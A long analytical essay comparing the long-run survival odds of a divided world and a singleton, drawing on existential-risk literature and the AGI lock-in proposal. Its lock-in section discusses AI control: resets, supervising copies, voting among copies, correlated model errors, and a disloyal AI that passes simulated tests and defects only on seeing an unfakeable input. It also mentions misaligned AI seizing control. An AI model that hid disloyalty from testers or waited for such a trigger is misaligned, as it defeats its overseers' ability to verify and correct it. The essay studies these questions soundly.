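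These theories support the claim that a divided world is dangerous, but they also predict that it will not stay divided. Jebari and Adler present their argument as a defence of the time of perils hypothesis. Deudney's institutions and the liberals' union would not be singletons. John Mearsheimer, whom Jebari and Adler oppose, more naturally supports the idea of a lasting hazard, because he thinks that states without a common authority will compete for power indefinitely. He regards institutions as tools of the strongest states and believes that the oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that long-range weapons, satellites and cyberwarfare have made the oceans less of a barrier, and they leave the dispute about institutions to others. If Mearsheimer is right, the first premise of the survival argument holds, but a singleton would be very hard to create.

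### Could unity reduce risk more than twentyfold?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that political unity would make a large enough difference. A united humanity would have reason to protect everyone, not just the citizens of one country. But several countries already contain about 5% of the world's population, and two contain more than 15%. Uniting the world would therefore multiply the number of people such a government has reason to protect by at most twenty. He concludes that reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it, which is orders of magnitude less than the increase needed to argue that the future will be safe.

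Jebari and Adler answer that unity would also change the structure of the system. Two rivals that fear each other may build weapons neither wants, and ending the rivalry would remove the reason to build them, regardless of how much either government cares about human survival. This is a good reply to the claim that twenty is the limit, but it does not show that the true figure is high enough. Jebari and Adler say that the size of the reduction is difficult to predict. If rivalry and failures of cooperation caused 90% of the hazard, ending them completely would reduce the hazard only tenfold. In the previous section's example, the singleton cut the rate from 1% to 0.01%. For that to happen, rivalry and failures of cooperation would have to cause 99% of the hazard, unless the singleton also reduced other kinds of risk.

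### Estimates of the risk this century

No one can measure the risk of extinction directly. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, so the risk is deeply uncertain. The available estimates are judgements, and they vary greatly with who makes them and which outcome they cover.

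*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 tournament that brought together existential-risk experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the result of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey in May and June 2026.

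| Forecasters | Outcome | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on these risks, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progresses rapidly | A catastrophe from any cause kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 15% |

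The highest figure comes from people who chose to work on these dangers. Their individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10%. The most recent figure, 15%, is for catastrophes that most people might survive. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for a catastrophe of that size was 20%, more than three times their figure for extinction. A range of 1% to 6% this century fairly summarizes the medians for extinction alone, but the forecasters disagree too much for any single number to be reliable.

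Some of these figures are also unsuitable as values of h because they include the chance of permanent disempowerment. A superintelligent AI that permanently took control of the world could itself be a singleton, and the survival argument should not count the chance of a singleton turning out badly as a danger of remaining multipolar.

Even a perfect estimate of the risk up to 2100 would not show that the risk recurs in later centuries. If the risk is 6% in every century, humanity has about a 0.2% chance of surviving the next hundred centuries. If it is 6% in this century and 0.1% in each one after that, the chance is about 85%. Much of the estimated risk may also come from a single event, the arrival of superhuman AI, which humanity may have to get through only once. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert in the 2026 survey attributes about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk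 to AI.

Thorstad gives the best reason to expect the risk to recur. People who think the risk is high today usually blame new technologies that are more destructive than any before them. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise unless humanity learns to manage new technologies as fast as it invents them.

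## How a multipolar world might become safe on its own

Some people who take extinction risk seriously disagree with the survival argument's first premise, that a divided world stays dangerous for as long as it lasts. They expect wiser institutions, greater wealth or the settlement of space to lower the hazard rate without a singleton.

### How fast the hazard must fall

Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazard rates of successive centuries. The chance of surviving all of them is

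`(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…`

As long as no single century makes extinction certain, this product is above zero if the hazards of all future centuries add up to a finite sum, and zero otherwise. When h is small, 1 − h is close to e^(−h), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. Any constant hazard above zero, however low, has an infinite sum, so it makes eventual extinction certain.

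Suppose the hazard is 10% in the first century and shrinks by 5% each century after that, to 9.5%, then about 9%, and so on. The hazards for all centuries add up to 0.1/0.05, or 2, so the chance of surviving forever is about 13%.

A hazard that falls towards zero can still fall too slowly to prevent extinction. If it is 10% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain. Even so, that world would have a 47% chance of lasting 100,000 years and a 19% chance of lasting a billion. A singleton with a constant hazard of 0.01% per century would have practically no chance of lasting a billion years. The chance of surviving to any given date depends on how large the sum is by then.

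In the original example, the multipolar world's hazard rate stayed at 1%. If the rate started at 1% but fell by 5% each century, the multipolar world would have an 82% chance of surviving forever. The singleton's chance of survival would never be higher than that, because it had only a 50% chance of surviving its creation. If the multipolar world's hazard rate started at 10% and fell at the same pace, the singleton would have the better chance of surviving to any date between about 800 and 1.4 million years from now. The multipolar world would have the better chance of surviving beyond that.

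Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, derive the same condition for a hazard that changes continuously: survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. They leave out natural risks, citing an estimate that these are below one in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. Surviving "forever" in such models therefore means that people never destroy themselves, though something else eventually destroys them.

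### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis describes a sudden fall instead of a gradual one. In the version that Thorstad models in *High risk, low reward*, humanity faces a high risk r in each of the next N centuries, and a much lower risk r₁ in every century after that. The value of the future is then

`V = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − r₁)/r₁`

This is a weighted average of the Simple Model's values for a world that stays dangerous forever and a world that is already safe. The weight on the safe world, (1 − r)^N, is the chance of surviving the dangerous period.

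Thorstad uses the model to calculate the value of reducing risk today. He sets r at 20% and considers an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. The table gives the action's value, measured in centuries of civilization at its present value.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
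| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

The action has great value only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Thorstad compares a short perilous period to a weekend in which a person has a 20% chance of dying each day but can expect a long life afterward. That person should spend a lot on surviving the weekend, but someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

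The test is easier if the multipolar world only has to do better than a singleton. Its hazard then only has to fall to the singleton's level before the crossover date. Once the hazards are equal, both worlds' chances of survival shrink at the same rate, so the singleton's can never overtake the multipolar world's. In the original example, the multipolar world has about 7,000 years to reach that level. At a hazard of one in six per century, it has less than 400 years, so the dangerous period would have to be as short as Ord expects.

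One reason to expect a short period is that some risks, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, may occur only once. Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts them with nuclear war, which becomes more likely the longer humanity is exposed to it. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case the danger never existed. A formula that repeats the same risk every century exaggerates the danger in both cases. But a long series of inventions, each dangerous once, would still produce a recurring hazard. Rendall's point weakens the first premise only if few such inventions remain, or if they become easier to survive.

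The researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that the rate will approach zero within a few centuries. He expects wealth and technology to protect humanity from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilization to protect it from biological attack. Neutral countries could learn to survive a nuclear winter, and local production would make economies easier to rebuild. He also counts on space settlement, on well-behaved AI that blocks dangerous AI, and on advanced technology that could keep policies in force. For example, the same AI could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

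Shulman gives each of these a sentence and does not estimate how much it would reduce the risk. The AI police would be a singleton, or very close to one, if they could enforce a treaty against every power on Earth forever, so they do not belong on a list of ways for a divided world to become safe. Thorstad leaves such an authority out of his critique, so his objections concern routes that would leave the world multipolar.

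### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord agrees, and compares humanity to a young person who has not yet developed prudence, patience and self-discipline. These would be virtues of civilization as a whole, so humanity might become more patient even if the average person did not. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect people to become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global risks.

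In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad complains that nobody has explained in detail why wisdom should increase dramatically or how the increase would lower the risk so far and so fast. Besides unity, with its twentyfold limit, he examines patience. Some countries have represented future generations through commissioners or citizens' assemblies, and these reforms have drawn more attention to the climate. But ending the time of perils would require a mostly impatient population to make great sacrifices for people in the very distant future. Thorstad expects voters to reject any system of government that gives the future much more weight than they do.

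This objection is strong against a drop of several orders of magnitude within two or three centuries, but weaker against a slow decline. A hazard that starts at 1% and falls by 5% each century takes about 9,000 years to reach 0.01%, and no generation has to be much wiser than its parents. But every generation would have to improve its defences faster than new technology created new dangers, and the hope that people will grow wiser is no reason to think they will keep that up.

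### Growing richer

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model offers a more definite mechanism. Some economists believe pollution follows an inverted U as countries develop, a pattern known as an environmental Kuznets curve. Poor societies accept pollution in exchange for growth, but as they get richer, they gain less from each extra unit of consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on a clean environment. Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to existential risk.

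His model economy has one sector that produces consumption goods and another that produces safety. Risk rises with the output of the first and falls with the output of the second. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, and does not raise risk much faster than safety spending lowers it, the best policy moves workers and research into safety until risk approaches zero. Humanity then has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

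Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but *High risk, low reward* raises several doubts about it. In the model, risk comes from consumption, not from the new technologies that most worry people like Ord. Moving workers into safety may also achieve little without new inventions, which can be dangerous themselves. Ord, for example, shares Sagan's worry about technology for deflecting asteroids. Finally, the result assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but safety is a global public good. Each country bears only part of the risk and would prefer that others spend the resources to reduce it.

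Trammell and Aschenbrenner built a later version that answers the first doubt. The hazard rate now depends directly on the level of technology, A, and on the share x of possible consumption that society allows itself:

`hazard = constant × A^α × x^β`

More advanced technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. Society can respond by giving up some consumption for safety, either by banning risky methods of production or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. At first people are poor and value consumption too highly to give any up, so the hazard rises. Later they begin to give some up, and the hazard falls.

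Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, like the series above that declined too slowly. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both of these last two cases.

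Economists often estimate γ to be above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in a simulation. In it, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% per year today and rises for about 25 years to just under 0.2%, which would add up to roughly a one in six chance over a century if it lasted. The risk then falls, at a long-run rate of about 0.4% per year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on. These figures are illustrative, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see. On their equations, two centuries after people start giving up consumption for safety, they are giving up more than 90% of what they could consume, although growth is fast enough that actual consumption still rises.

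Thorstad's doubt about safety technology applies, in a different form, to the model's assumption that β is greater than α. Under this assumption, society can always reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. If it were false, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent a catastrophe. The assumption is untested because nobody has measured how the risk of extinction responds to spending.

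The assumption of optimal policy is harder to defend in a multipolar world. In the model, a single planner chooses x for the whole of civilization. The planner discounts the future by 2% per year in the simulation, so the result does not require unusual patience. But independent powers have no common planner, and each would like the others to make the sacrifice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefits they find. Their model supports the idea that people in a rich world would want to be safe, but it assumes that they could act on that wish. Independent powers would need treaties, or a union of states like those Jebari and Adler describe, to coordinate their policies as the planner does.

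The model also implies that stopping technological progress could be a dangerous way for a singleton to seek safety. If the danger comes from having particular technologies, a society that stops while it still has them faces the same hazard rate forever and is certain to be destroyed eventually. Faster growth would shorten its time at each dangerous level. But if the danger comes from inventing new technologies, as in Bostrom's urn, stopping altogether would be safest, and faster growth could raise or lower the risk.

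### Spreading through space

A civilization with many independent settlements could lose several of them and survive. Suppose there are n settlements, that each has an independent chance p of being destroyed in a given century, and that one event, with probability c, could destroy them all at once. The chance that nobody survives the century is

`c + (1 − c) × p^n`

With ten settlements and a p of 10%, the second term is about one in ten billion. If c is 0.1%, the overall risk is still 0.1%, and adding settlements would hardly change it, because dispersal protects against local failures but not against a shared cause.

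If c were zero, even slow expansion would satisfy the finite-sum condition. A civilization that began with one settlement, added another each century and replaced any it lost would face hazards of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on in successive centuries, and would have an 89% chance of surviving forever. Replacing losses is essential, because ten settlements that never replaced lost ones would probably all be gone within about 3,000 years.

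Most of the argument is about c. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad agrees that settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for very little of the risk in estimates like Ord's. He doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that had taken control of all life on Earth, or that people able to infect everyone on Earth would fail to get a pathogen to another planet. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that settlements light years apart would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere. Thorstad replies that this protection is many millennia away, which is too late if the hazard rate is one in six per century but might not be if it is 1%, with 7,000 years until the crossover.

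Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that planets would share fewer risks than Ord and Thorstad suppose. Ord thinks that hostile AI would probably reach every planet if it reached one. Rendall answers that an AI transmitted as information needs someone to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. With enough settlements, only a few would have to hide successfully for humanity to survive. A commenter on Rendall's post objected that an AI trying to kill everyone could send an automated probe, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Another doubted that settlements would be independent, since settlers would need very advanced technology to stay alive and might rely on Earth for it.

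Settlements might also fight one another. Deudney warns that the solar system could come to resemble the scattered islands of Polynesia, but armed with hydrogen bombs. The philosopher Émile Torres adds that no common government could keep the peace across such distances. Rendall thinks the same distances would make war difficult and mostly pointless. He notes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight, presumably because they have so little to do with each other, and that barriers such as the Amazon may explain why South American states have fought few wars. He expects defenders to have the advantage because they could see an attack coming from far away, but he is unsure whether an energy weapon could work between stars.

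The most worrying possibility is a weapon that could destroy every settlement and that no defence could stop. One of Rendall's readers suggested self-replicating machines, or a physics experiment that set off the collapse of space itself. The danger would then grow with the number of settlements, because somebody in any of them might build such a thing, just as it grew with the number of people able to engineer a pathogen. The reader proposed either staying in the solar system until humanity had worked out how to govern a larger civilization, or placing an independent AI in every colony to find and destroy dangerous technology. The second remedy would bring back something like a singleton, and the reader feared it could turn into tyranny.

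### What uncertainty does to the example

None of these routes is certain to work, but most of the singleton's advantage in the original example comes from assuming that they are all certain to fail.

Suppose the multipolar world has a 30% chance of reaching the singleton's hazard rate of 0.01% after ten centuries, and a 70% chance of staying at 1% forever. Its chance of surviving 100,000 years is

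`0.7 × 0.99^1000 + 0.3 × 0.99^10 × 0.9999^990`

The first term is about 0.003% and the second about 24.6%. The singleton's chance is still 45%, so its advantage falls from about 10,000 to 1, when the hazard was certain to stay at 1%, to less than 2 to 1. The break-even quality rises from 2% to about 56%, so someone who maximizes expected value would no longer accept a singleton that destroyed half the value of every future century.

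The outcome depends mainly on the probability that the multipolar world becomes safe. The other numbers in this table are the same as in the example. The last column gives the highest transition risk at which the singleton would still be more likely than the multipolar world to last 100,000 years.

| Chance that the multipolar world becomes safe | Singleton's advantage at 100,000 years | Break-even quality | Highest transition risk |
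|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 to 1 | 2% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 55 to 1 | 4% | 99% |
| 10% | 5.5 to 1 | 20% | 91% |
| 30% | 1.8 to 1 | 56% | 73% |
| 50% | 1.1 to 1 | 92% | 55% |

Even a 1% chance that a multipolar world becomes safe on its own removes more than 99% of the singleton's survival advantage, though it hardly changes the break-even quality, which is how good the singleton must be to be worth having. If the chance is about 55%, the advantage disappears, and the singleton would have to be at least as good as the multipolar world.

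The scenario in which a multipolar world stays dangerous adds almost nothing to its chance of surviving into the distant future. A multipolar world that still existed after 100,000 years would almost certainly have become safe. From then on it would face the same hazard as the singleton, so the singleton's lead would level off at 1.8 to 1. The chance of long-run survival therefore depends mostly on the safest scenario that one takes seriously. Shulman takes the point from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate determines how much the distant future counts.

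As in Sotos's model, uncertainty raises the chance of survival even if the hazard never falls. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% per year is at least ten times too high. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, and never changes, humanity has an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years. At the average of the two rates, 0.055%, the chance would be only 0.4%.

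People disagree about how probable the safe scenario is. Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%, but his safe states include ones that AI police maintain. Rendall's 5% or 10% likewise includes the chance of a benign singleton. An estimate for the multipolar world alone would have to exclude these cases. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would survive long enough to reach it. The product is 1%, which he considers easily enough to make preventing extinction enormously valuable. In the table above, 1% would still leave the singleton far ahead.

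Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Reflective Altruism, 2025) objects to this way of arguing. He argues that people can invent endless scenarios about the distant future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. He would give practically no weight to a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols. The time of perils hypothesis, in its ambitious form, combines several strong claims: the risk is now 10% or 20% per century, it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. He does not think this combination deserves even a 1% probability until someone gives a good argument for it.

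The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied to Reflective Altruism that people can reasonably disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell finds Shulman's case fairly plausible. The safe scenario in the example is also less ambitious than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, because the hazard starts at 1% and has a thousand years to fall a hundredfold. Still, the 30% figure is an assumption, and no evidence given for the routes above establishes it. The singleton's hazard rate of 0.01% is also an assumption, and it too would have to hold for hundreds of thousands of years.

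## How a locked-in order could keep its own risk near zero

The survival argument's second premise is that a stable singleton would have a hazard rate near zero and keep it there. The most detailed case that any order could last long enough for this to matter is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would or should build such an institution.

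To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its risk of collapse below about one in 14,000 per century. For a trillion years, the limit is one in 14 billion.

States have never lasted nearly that long, but Finnveden and colleagues consider their record weak evidence about institutions run by AGI. Some states fell to invaders, and others changed when a leader died, new technology favoured new values, or the army stopped obeying. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AGI officials would not age or desert. The absence of aging may matter less than it seems. In an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues cite, abolishing aging would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

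### Preserving the rules

A written constitution leaves a lot unsaid, and after its writers die nobody can ask them what they meant. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds as well as texts. These could be digital copies of human brains, or AGIs that had discussed a wide range of difficult cases with the founders. They could hold almost any goal, from making decisions democratically to ensuring reverence for a particular religion. Such minds would be computer files, so keeping them unchanged is a data storage problem that engineers largely know how to solve.

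The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a vote of three fails only when at least two are wrong, which has probability

`3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%`

With five copies, an error requires at least three to be wrong, and the chance of that falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts the chance roughly thirtyfold.

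In the forum discussion *AGI and lock in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve data for a billion years, and Finnveden calculated the answer for a petabyte (a million gigabytes). He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping per day, and that the computer resets all copies of each bit to their majority value daily. A bit stored only once would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still contain about a million errors, but with five it would have a 99.99% chance of containing none. Five backups in different places, to guard against earthquakes and accidental deletion, bring the total to 25 petabytes. This much duplication would be a heavy burden for all of a civilization's data, but a small one for the minds of a few decision-makers.

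Adding copies, like adding settlements in space, doesn't help against a single cause that affects them all. A meteorite that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, so backups have to be far apart. But distance doesn't protect against a design flaw that every copy shares.

### Preventing drift

Error correction ensures that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but an AI's goals might still change as it learns. The AI has to keep learning, because enforcing old rules in a changing world requires new facts and skills. If its goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, learning may not change them. Human values, however, seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience can alter, and an AGI's goals may be similar.

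Finnveden and colleagues would therefore give as little power as possible to systems that have learned a lot. The institution would often reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested version. If a job required long experience, fresher copies would supervise the experienced one and block anything catastrophic. For important or unfamiliar decisions, the institution would run several unaltered copies of the original mind and brief each one differently. If their verdicts depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, it would know that something other than the original values was affecting the result. A majority vote among many similar systems would remove drift that was effectively random.

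Some questions might still produce disagreement that no amount of checking could resolve. A cautious institution could refuse to consider them and pick a mediocre but safe option. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, and even all technological progress, to prevent new dilemmas.

A commenter on *AGI and lock in* described a failure that could get past these checks. A civilization is committed to maximizing pleasure, and one of its AIs finds an argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the AIs share the flaw in reasoning that makes it persuasive, so the copies that check it agree. A ban on philosophy might not help, because it is unclear how to build a filter that reliably catches such arguments, and new technology often raises philosophical questions. One reply broadly accepted this concern for civilizations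 that want to keep thinking about their values, but expected competent ones to reach the right answers eventually.

### Whether the enforcers would be reliable

Tests of current AI models suggest that shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different companies which of two answers was better in each of 400 cases. On average, the models were right 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93%. The models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. On a second set of 300 cases, the vote was slightly less accurate than the average model.

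Voting can even be less accurate than relying on the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but voting did not always select it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

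A singleton's voters would probably be copies of one very capable system, which makes the problem worse. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues did not find that the developer mattered much for leading models, but they found that combining leading models with weaker ones roughly doubled the independent evidence. The mixed panel's vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies.

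These experiments measure judgement, and a model can misjudge an answer without any change in its goals, so they cannot show whether training gives an AI goals that last. But most of the proposed safeguards against drift have AIs judge other AIs, and if those AIs all share a blind spot, drift could go unnoticed.

The safeguards also depend on the original system being loyal, which is the weakest step in the argument. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. They think lock-in requires solving only an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough and roughly correct values might be too. The AI also would not have to compete with unaligned systems, because a dominant institution could ban them and take its time. However, humanity may deploy AGI widely before anyone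 solves even this easier version, and Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would then end up ruling the world.

Digital minds are easier to test than human officials, because an institution could run thousands of copies through simulated crises. To be 95% confident that a system's risk of betrayal is below 0.01% per century, testers would need about 30,000 simulated centuries without a betrayal. The test is only meaningful if the simulations are realistic and the system cannot recognize them. Finnveden and colleagues note that some inputs are easy to recognize but very hard to fake, such as the factors of an extremely large number. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw one. They suggest supervising systems closely whenever such an input appears, and examining the systems' internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution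 willing to fund the work could develop AGI transparent enough to examine this way.

### Preventing disruption

Even with loyal enforcers, the institution would have to survive disasters and opponents. Copies elsewhere could rebuild whatever a local disaster destroyed. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years. Machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy, and germs would not infect them.

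If the institution did not need people's labor, they could not bring it down by going on strike. Rebels would face loyal AIs that far outnumbered them, and in principle one AI could watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched, so constant surveillance would require much cheaper computing. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for space without permission. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about computer security, because centralization might allow a hack to do worldwide damage.

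They accept that an alien civilization could be strong enough to end the institution's rule, though the models they rely on suggest that contact is billions of years away. Usable energy and matter will also run out eventually, and physics we don't yet know about could end the institution's rule too. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have left only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled all of them by then would never meet an outsider after that.

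### How likely such stability is

Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, because they cannot show that they have identified every way values might change. They are especially confident that a civilization could be stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they would put the probability that this is feasible at 20% or higher.

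The singleton's chance of long-run survival is roughly proportional to its chance of being stable. Suppose, pessimistically, that the example's singleton has only a 20% chance of being stable, and that otherwise it soon collapses and the hazard rate returns to 1%. Its chance of surviving 100,000 years falls from 45% to 9%. That is still far higher than the 0.004% for a multipolar world that is certain to stay dangerous. But a multipolar world with a 10% chance of becoming safe on its own would have an 8% chance of surviving that long, almost the same as the singleton's.

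A regime could at first make itself only stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to improve its AI and decide what to make permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty.

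Whether such a regime lasts depends on how its risks add up over time, as with the multipolar world's hazard rate. If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first stage and halves in each later one, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% in every stage, the regime is certain to fall eventually, but it would still have a 12% chance of lasting ten million years because each stage is twice as long as the one before.

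MacAskill is more willing than Finnveden and colleagues to predict that something like this will happen. He imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, gives it control of the police and army, and reloads the original version to check its successors, as if the US Supreme Court could consult Madison and Hamilton. Leaders might also stop aging, or create citizens certain to support the regime, which would then need little surveillance. He thinks some people in power would probably use such methods, since rulers have often tried to entrench themselves. He expects about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be to be resolved this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

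Some of MacAskill's mechanisms could work without a singleton. If territory became and remained much easier to defend than to attack, several powers could coexist indefinitely. Countries could also build AIs to enforce a treaty between them, provided that each could verify the others' systems. A treaty that bound every power forever would be close to a singleton, like Shulman's AI police, but a permanent balance of power would not. If such a balance also prevented catastrophic wars, it would weaken the claim that a multipolar world must stay dangerous.

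### Decay and unplanned endings

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can exist indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot. He adds that software is also immortal but "consistently rots".

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how large programs rot. Each change tends to connect parts that used to be separate, which makes further changes more expensive, and the owners usually end up discarding the program and writing a new one. Legal systems also become more tangled and harder to change over time. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay in the same way, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent this. Error correction would not prevent it, because this rot comes from deliberate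 changes. Resetting the system would remove the tangle, but also whatever the system had learned about a changed world. The problem would be smallest for an order that had stopped changing altogether.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky agrees that advanced technology could remove many causes of change, including aging, the turnover of generations and natural disasters. He is less sure that it would remove competition between societies, since rival governments could still attack one another. A singleton would end this competition within its own domain, so his doubt is mainly about whether one would arise. He says he is far from confident in his thinking here.

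Even a very small chance of ending limits how long an order can be expected to last. *Until the stars burn out* shows that a locked-in state with a constant chance k of ending each year will last about 1/k years on average. The post's guess, with roughly 50% confidence, is that k is between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion, which would give an average duration of 100,000 to a trillion years. At the highest k in this range, the risk is about 0.1% per century. If every such ending meant extinction, the example's break-even quality would rise from 2% to about 20%.

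But some endings would be harmless. For instance, an AI might abandon a policy because it found a better way to achieve its goals. So the chance that an order ends differs from s, the singleton's hazard rate.

### A stable regime and a surviving population

A regime's survival is distinct from humanity's, since a regime can fall without anyone dying and an AI-run regime could continue after everyone had died. Most of the protections that Finnveden and colleagues describe are for the machines. A pandemic that killed every human or a volcanic winter that destroyed the world's crops would leave the AI enforcers running. Finnveden and colleagues also observe that a dominant institution could in principle replace its whole population with loyal AIs, though they consider this far more than stability would require.

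Past rulers needed subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight, so even cruel ones had a reason to keep most of them alive. A regime whose AIs did this work would have that reason only if its goals included human survival. If its constitution banned weapons of mass destruction and left everything else to individuals, the population could fall by half every century without anyone breaking a rule. At that rate, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 3,300 years.

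Whether this would count as failure depends on what is supposed to survive. It would satisfy Max-PS, as would an AI takeover. But someone who wants humanity itself to survive needs a singleton that can stay in power, is committed to keeping people alive, and is able to do so.

Stagnation would make the regime more stable but could put its subjects in greater danger. If the regime stopped technological progress too early, they would remain exposed to asteroids, supervolcanoes and any dangerous technologies they already had. Changes in the Sun will also make Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals in one to two billion years, and a regime that had banned the research needed for space travel could not move its subjects elsewhere.

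## How a singleton could fail or cause a catastrophe

An authority strong enough to prevent disasters could still neglect extinction risks or add to them. It could also break up after a few centuries, or fail to survive a war started by its creation.

### All the eggs in one basket

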